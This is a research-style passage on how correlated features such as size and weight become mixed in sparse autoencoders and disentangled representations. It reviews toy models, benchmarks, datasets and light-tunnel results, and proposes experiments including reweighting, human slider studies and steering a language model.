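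The theorem requires only that the features sometimes occur together, so it covers independent features too. If size and weight were independent, turning the latent halfway would still reduce the error from 0.25 to 0.125. In the experiment with five features, where the limit was much milder, the mixing did depend on correlation. A second theorem shows that when L0 is too low, the correct solution isn't a local optimum, so training moves away from it even after starting there.

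This undermines the common practice of choosing the sparse autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error at a given L0. In a larger toy model with 50 features, an average of 11 were active at a time. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73, while one with the correct features had an error of 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct features.

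Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents remained correct. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it to 11 during training recovered the true features, whereas starting too low and raising it left many latents wrong. A version called JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent, tended to settle near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalties. Mixing can therefore be avoided, at least in toy models with enough latents.

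### A larger benchmark

Researchers can inspect every latent in a model with 50 features, but language models probably represent many thousands of features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features were much more common than others, all had weak random correlations, and 10,880 belonged to hierarchies like the one linking golden retrievers to dogs. The sparse autoencoders had 4,096 latents, one for every four features.

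The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and calculates its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The score combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best sparse autoencoder | about 0.88 |
| Linear classifiers trained with labels | 0.974 |

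The comparison isn't quite equal, because the classifiers had labels and covered the 4,096 most common features, while two latents could match the same feature. Still, the classifiers show that the activations contained enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, despite the dependence and superposition. The sparse autoencoders failed to extract some of that information.

The best score came from a Matryoshka autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger and larger sets. This encourages the first latents to represent general features. The autoencoder detected features well despite its relatively poor reconstructions. Another design, which chooses latents one at a time, had the best reconstructions but detected features poorly. As in the toy models, low reconstruction error did not reliably indicate that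 the latents matched the features.

Stronger correlations improved the reconstructions and lowered the F1 scores, as would be expected if the autoencoders were mixing features. But F1 fell only slightly, so correlation is probably not the main reason for the gap between 0.88 and 0.974. The hierarchies and the shortage of latents may matter more. Both also involve dependence. In a hierarchy, one feature implies another, as golden retriever implies dog, and the hedging that results from too few latents is harmful mainly when the missing features are correlated with the others.

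### How far the toy results carry over

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's true features, so the evidence from real models is less direct. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and measured the average similarity between the latents' directions. In the toy models, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions.

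In both language models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents detected known concepts best at around that value. Many publicly available sparse autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so their latents may well be mixtures. However, the similarity in Gemma was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it more to rule out bad settings than to find the best one.

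The toy models also differ from language models in how their features are arranged. Their feature directions are at right angles or overlap at random, so they don't reflect which features occur together. *SynthSAEBench* starts from random directions and then pushes them apart. But in the word-list autoencoders, correlated words had similar directions, and the axes in the Llama and Gemma models followed human associations.

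This complicates the use of similarity as a warning sign. If a language model's own directions for "soft" and "kind" have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a sparse autoencoder that recovers them perfectly will have two latents with a similarity of 0.3. An autoencoder that mixes two perpendicular features could also have two latents with that similarity. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the model's directions from another source. But the usual ways of finding them, such as averaging the differences between opposites, can also mix correlated features.

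## Which datasets and experiments could test this?

To test whether a model mixes size with weight, a researcher needs each object's true size and weight, and the model needs inputs from which it could infer both. The standard disentanglement datasets meet these conditions for features such as colour and position, but not for weight.

### What existing datasets can show

Träuble and colleagues name five popular image collections whose factors are perfectly independent: dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB and MPI3D. Because every combination of factors is available, a researcher can create almost any dependence by choosing how often to draw each image. Roth and colleagues published the code for their experiments, which cover up to 14 patterns of correlation.

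Even in these collections, whether the factors are independent depends on how one defines them. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that dSprites objects with the same scale value but different shapes cover different numbers of pixels. Shape is therefore independent of scale but not of area.

Other synthetic datasets let one factor affect another. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, mention benchmarks based on computer games and three-dimensional scenes, which they value because nobody designed them around the assumptions of a particular method. A programmer still decided how the factors in these benchmarks depend on one another, whereas the dependence in natural video comes from real scenes. Klindt and colleagues (2021) used natural video in which the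 position and size of objects had been measured, but an object's size in a frame also depends on its distance from the camera.

For human judgements, *THINGSplus* is the most useful source because it covers both size and heaviness. Participants placed each object on a size scale and marked the range of sizes it usually comes in, with about 45 usable answers per object. In a separate task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each object was heavy, with about 40 ratings per object. The size ratings are very reliable. For 73 objects that an earlier study had measured, they correlated at 0.97 with the logarithm of the object's diagonal.

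The size and heaviness ratings came from different tasks, so a passing impression of an object is less likely to have inflated both. But the instructions didn't define size, so some people may have judged length and others volume. The heaviness scale also has a ceiling. If people strongly agree that a washing machine is heavy, they can't rate an aircraft carrier any higher. And the ratings describe kinds of object, so a researcher can't use them to determine whether the suitcase in a particular photograph is full.

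In *The visual and semantic features that predict object memory* (2021), Hovhannisyan, Clarke and colleagues asked 566 people to list features of 995 photographed objects, with about 30 people per photograph. Antal and de Almeida object that some answers describe the scene instead of the object. For a picture of a toy basket, people mostly wrote that it was full of toys. Features could therefore look dependent just because the photographer put two things in the same picture.

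Finally, some physical devices let an experimenter set the factors directly. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) introduced two, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose inner workings are well understood. The light tunnel measures 41 variables, and an experimenter can set 32 of them, according to *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026).

| Data | What researchers know | What the data can test | Limitation for size and weight |
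|---|---|---|---|
| Images with independent factors: dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB, MPI3D | Every factor, in every combination | The effect of adding a chosen dependence | No weights |
| Synthetic scenes with causal links | The factors and how they affect one another | Whether a method can handle factors that cause one another | The programmer decides how size and weight are related |
| Natural video | Position and size in the image | Realistic dependence and changes over time | No weights, and distance affects apparent size |
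| Object photographs with ratings or listed features | What people say about each object | How strongly nameable features depend on each other | No measured weight for the object in the picture |
| Devices with adjustable settings | The settings | Whether a method works with real sensors | The settings are things like brightness and angle |

### Weight needs a second channel

A photograph can show an object's shape and material, but not its weight. Peters and colleagues note that looking at an object reveals nothing about cavities inside it. A model given only photographs can at best guess weight from size and other visible features. A latent for weight would then depend on size whatever the training method, so an experiment using only photographs could not show whether the method had failed.

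The missing information could come from text, such as the dimensions and weights that online shops list. Alternatively, a robot could lift each object while a sensor records the force. Lifting a mass m with upward acceleration a takes a force of m(g + a), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so we can calculate the mass from the force.

Both of these channels could make the task too easy. If size comes only from the camera and weight only from a force sensor, an encoder might represent them separately just because they arrive as separate inputs. A shop's description already lists size and weight as separate numbers.

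Simulated motion avoids this problem because both features affect the same video. Falling wouldn't help, since without air resistance all objects fall equally fast. Collisions would. Suppose a ball of mass M and speed u hits a stationary object of mass m head-on and no energy is lost. The object moves off at a speed of

2Mu / (M + m).

An object as heavy as the ball moves off at speed u, and one nine times as heavy moves off at 0.2u. The simulator can also give any mass to an object of any size, so a researcher can choose the joint distribution of size and mass, but success in a simulator may not carry over to real objects.

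### What happened on a real device

Gamella and colleagues used the light tunnel to check whether methods for recovering causal factors work outside simulations. In the tunnel, a camera photographs a coloured light through two rotating polarising filters. The five factors were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained with labels could predict all five from new images, so the images contained enough information to recover them.

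They tested three methods from three different families, and also ran each on simulated images and measurements made from the same kinds of input.

The contrastive method compares ordinary data with data in which an experimenter has shifted one factor. It received 60,000 images. Its latents had a mean correlation with the true factors of 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. The real images contain noise from the flickering light and the camera, and Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to this noise.

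The multiview method looks for factors that two sets of measurements share. It recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors, but it could not recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though each angle sensor measured its filter's angle almost perfectly.

CITRIS, the last method, learns from sequences labeled at each step with the factor an experimenter changed. Each latent should predict its own factor with an R² near 1, but the average R² was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 in the simulation.

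The filter angles are a useful comparison for weight because they are hard to see. How much light gets through depends on the difference between the two angles, so the individual angles show up mainly in reflections around the edge of the image. A network trained with labels could find the angles, but the multiview method, with the same architecture but no labels, couldn't.

These failures don't show how much harm dependence does, because Gamella and colleagues trained the methods on dependent factors and didn't repeat the training with independent ones. For the contrastive method, dependence can't explain the gap between real and simulated images, because the same inputs produced both sets of images. For the other two methods, they can't rule out problems with network design or too little data. They also warn that only failure on the tunnel is really informative, since a method that succeeds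 there may still fail elsewhere.

However, the tunnel could test dependence directly. An experimenter could draw the red and green brightness with a correlation of 0.67, the same as between the volume and mass of household objects, and then draw them independently. The camera, the noise and the range of each colour would stay the same.

### Train with and without the dependence

The five experiments described from here on are proposals, although other researchers have already run parts of some of them.

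The simplest experiment is to train the same kind of model twice on the same objects, once with their natural joint distribution and once with size and weight made independent. For the big/heavy table, one can make them independent by applying the reweighting from the score of Suter and colleagues to training. Each object's multiplier is the share its combination of size and weight would have if the two were independent, divided by the share it actually has.

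| | Share of objects | Multiplier | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big and heavy | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Big and light | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Small and heavy | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Small and light | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Half of the adjusted sample is still big and half is still heavy, so only the dependence has changed. But a few objects now count for a lot, which reduces the effective sample size. This is the square of the sum of the multipliers, divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 objects, it is 1,000² / 2,778 = 360, or 36% of the original number.

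If size and weight agree for a fraction a of the objects, the dataset's effective size is 4a(1 − a) times the original. That would be 79% of the original at 73% agreement, the rate among real household objects, and 4% at 99% agreement.

This loss could affect the result by itself, so the experiment needs a third model. It would use the same multipliers, but with the 5s assigned to a random tenth of the objects, regardless of size and weight. Its effective sample size would also be 36%, but size and weight would still be dependent.

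If dependence causes entanglement, the model trained on independent features should have a lower pairwise entanglement score for size and weight than either of the other models. If it scores no lower than the model with random multipliers, dependence isn't the main problem for that method and data. The method should first pass a test on data with independent factors, because a method that can't separate any factors would also show no difference. Träuble and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by adding correlation to Shapes3D.

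Exact measurements are harder to adjust than yes-or-no labels. If log volume and log mass follow a bell curve, the average squared multiplier is finite only when their correlation is below 0.5. At 0.67, a few very unusual objects would dominate the adjusted sample, even if more objects were collected. Adjusting by the yes-or-no labels avoids this but leaves a correlation of 0.48 between the exact values. It might be better to reduce the correlation from 0.67 to 0.5, which keeps 85% of the effective sample size, and check whether entanglement also falls. In a simulator, one could instead generate objects whose volume and mass are independent.

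### Swap the statistics of man-made and natural objects

Peters and colleagues found that volume and density were correlated among the liftable man-made objects they measured, but not in their small sample of natural ones. Experiments could therefore test two pairs of features that should respond in opposite ways.

Suppose that volume varies equally in both groups, and so does density. The trend for man-made objects then gives the following correlations between logarithms.

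| Pair of features | Man-made statistics | Natural statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and density | −0.57 | 0 |
| Volume and weight | 0.66 | 0.79 |

A model trained with natural statistics should therefore entangle volume with density less, and volume with weight more, than one trained with man-made statistics. A general difficulty, such as noisy information about weight, would not explain changes in opposite directions. If both entanglement scores moved in the same direction, or neither moved, correlation strength would be a poor guide to what models entangle.

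A fair test could use a simulator to give the same shapes either set of statistics, because photographs of staplers and pears also differ in colour, texture and shape. The zero correlation in the table was estimated from only 28 natural objects, and estimating a correlation near zero to within 0.1 takes almost 400.

### Test large, light objects and small, heavy ones

A model that has merged size and weight should make its worst mistakes on objects like beach balls and lead fishing weights. In the earlier example, where log volume and log mass have a correlation of 0.67, the beach ball is one standard deviation above average in log volume and one below in log mass. Its "bigness" is average, so an estimate of its log mass from bigness alone would be one standard deviation too high.

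Some error in this direction would be reasonable even with separate latents. If the model's information about log mass contains noise with variance 0.1, the best estimate combines that information with what is normal for the object's volume, and would be 0.26 standard deviations too high. This error shrinks to zero as the noise does, but the bigness code's error remains, so the experiment should use several noise levels.

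The model may also do badly on unusual objects simply because it has seen few of them. To check this, one can test it on objects that are equally unusual but fit the trend. Under the bell curve, an object 2.25 standard deviations above average in both volume and mass is as improbable as the large, light one. If the model does equally badly on both, rarity would explain the errors just as well as merging does. The comparison isn't perfect, since the large, heavy object is also extreme on each feature separately.

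Dorrell and colleagues argue that the support, meaning which combinations of feature values occur, matters more than the correlation. Two training sets with the same mutual information between size and weight could test this. One would contain no small, heavy objects, while the other would contain all four combinations of small or large and light or heavy. If missing combinations are the main problem, errors on small, heavy objects should be much larger after training on the first set. Roughly equal errors would count against that view. Montero and colleagues have already withheld combinations of shape, colour and position, but they did not match the amount of dependence in this way.

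### Give people composite or separate controls

A disentanglement score doesn't show whether people can understand a code. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) reports models that scored nearly perfectly on simple shapes but, on visual inspection, had usually learned only two of the five factors well.

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, developed a test of how well people can use a latent code. A participant sees two images and tries to make one match the other by moving sliders, one for each latent. On dSprites, the images had to agree by 90%, and participants could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

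Ross and colleagues compared an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. They used dSprites and Sinelines, a dataset in which each example is a straight line plus a wave. For each dataset, 15 online workers tried all three models.

| Data | Model | DCI score | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
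| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |

On handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown, people solved 38% of questions with an autoencoder, 62% with a β-TCVAE and 73% with a version with a separate control for the digit. This analysis excluded workers who solved no questions. With ten-latent models, it kept 42% of those who used the autoencoder but 88% of those who used the version with the digit control, so the real difference between the two may be larger than reported.

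A simpler test, in which participants saw examples of what one latent did and then judged whether its value in a new example was low, medium or high, did not work. On Sinelines, they were right more often for the autoencoder (81%) than for the true factors (65%). People who described their thinking aloud said they matched pictures without trying to understand the latent. An experiment on composite features should therefore have people control a model as well as predict what it does.

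None of this compares composite axes with separate ones for correlated features. The nearest evidence is one participant's experience with the variational autoencoder on dSprites. Two sliders moved the object diagonally, which confused the participant. But horizontal and vertical position are independent in dSprites, so nothing in the data would make a diagonal seem natural. The movement was also curved.

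In *GANravel* (2023), participants adjusted directions in an image generator until one attribute changed without another, such as age without gender. This shows that people can ask for separate controls and recognise them, but not that such controls help them work better.

A direct test would use objects whose log volume and log mass have a correlation of 0.67, and show both features on the screen, perhaps with a picture and a weighing scale. Each participant would get one of three pairs of sliders. Suppose the starting object and the target are both chosen at random, and the mismatch between them is the sum of the squared differences in standardised log volume and log mass. The mismatch averages 4 at the start. The table shows how much remains after a participant sets one slider correctly.

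| Sliders | Slider set first | Remaining mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Size and weight | Size | 2.00 |
| Size and "heavier than expected for its volume" | Size | 1.10 |
| "Bigness" and "heavy for its size" | Bigness | 0.66 |

For typical objects, participants therefore get close to the target fastest with the composite sliders. But making an object heavier without changing its size requires moving both composite sliders, whereas either of the other pairs requires moving only one. Participants should do both kinds of task.

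If people think in composites, they should solve the typical tasks faster and more often with the composite sliders. That result would count against the view that people always find separate features easier. If people did better with separate sliders even on these tasks, it would count against the idea that they think in composites. The experiment would need many more people than the earlier one. If success rates vary between people by 25 percentage points, about as much as they did for Ross and colleagues, detecting a difference of 10 points with 80% probability takes about 100 people per pair of sliders.

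### Steer a language model on size and ask about weight

Weight can't be seen, but text often mentions it, so language models offer a way to study it. Kozlowski and Boutyline have shown that steering a word along one rating scale changes a model's answers on related scales. To test size and weight in the same way, one could steer the model's representation of a suitcase towards "big" and ask the model whether the suitcase weighs more than 20 kg.

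If the model reports a heavier suitcase after steering, that would not show that it has merged the size and weight features, because big suitcases usually are heavier. The size of the change is more informative. One could first measure how much the steering increases the reported volume. If the volume becomes eight times as large, the reported weight should rise by a factor of about 3.2 if the model follows the household trend, and by a factor of eight if it keeps density constant.

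Including the weight in the prompt can separate inference from overlapping directions. If the prompt includes a weight of 15 kg for the suitcase, its size has no bearing on whether it weighs more than 20 kg, so steering on size should not change the answer of a model that only infers weight from size. If steering still pushes the answer towards "more than 20 kg", the size direction probably overlaps with the weight direction. If the answer stays the same, the test gives no sign of overlap. The experiment also needs random steering directions of the same length, since any large change to the activations might disrupt the model's answers.

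As with the soft–hard axis, the choice of words matters too, because pairs like "elephant" and "mouse" also differ in weight. A researcher could use the ratings in *THINGSplus* to choose pairs that differ in size but have similar ratings for heaviness. If only the direction built from ordinary pairs changes the answers about weight, the mixing came from the choice of words, not the model.
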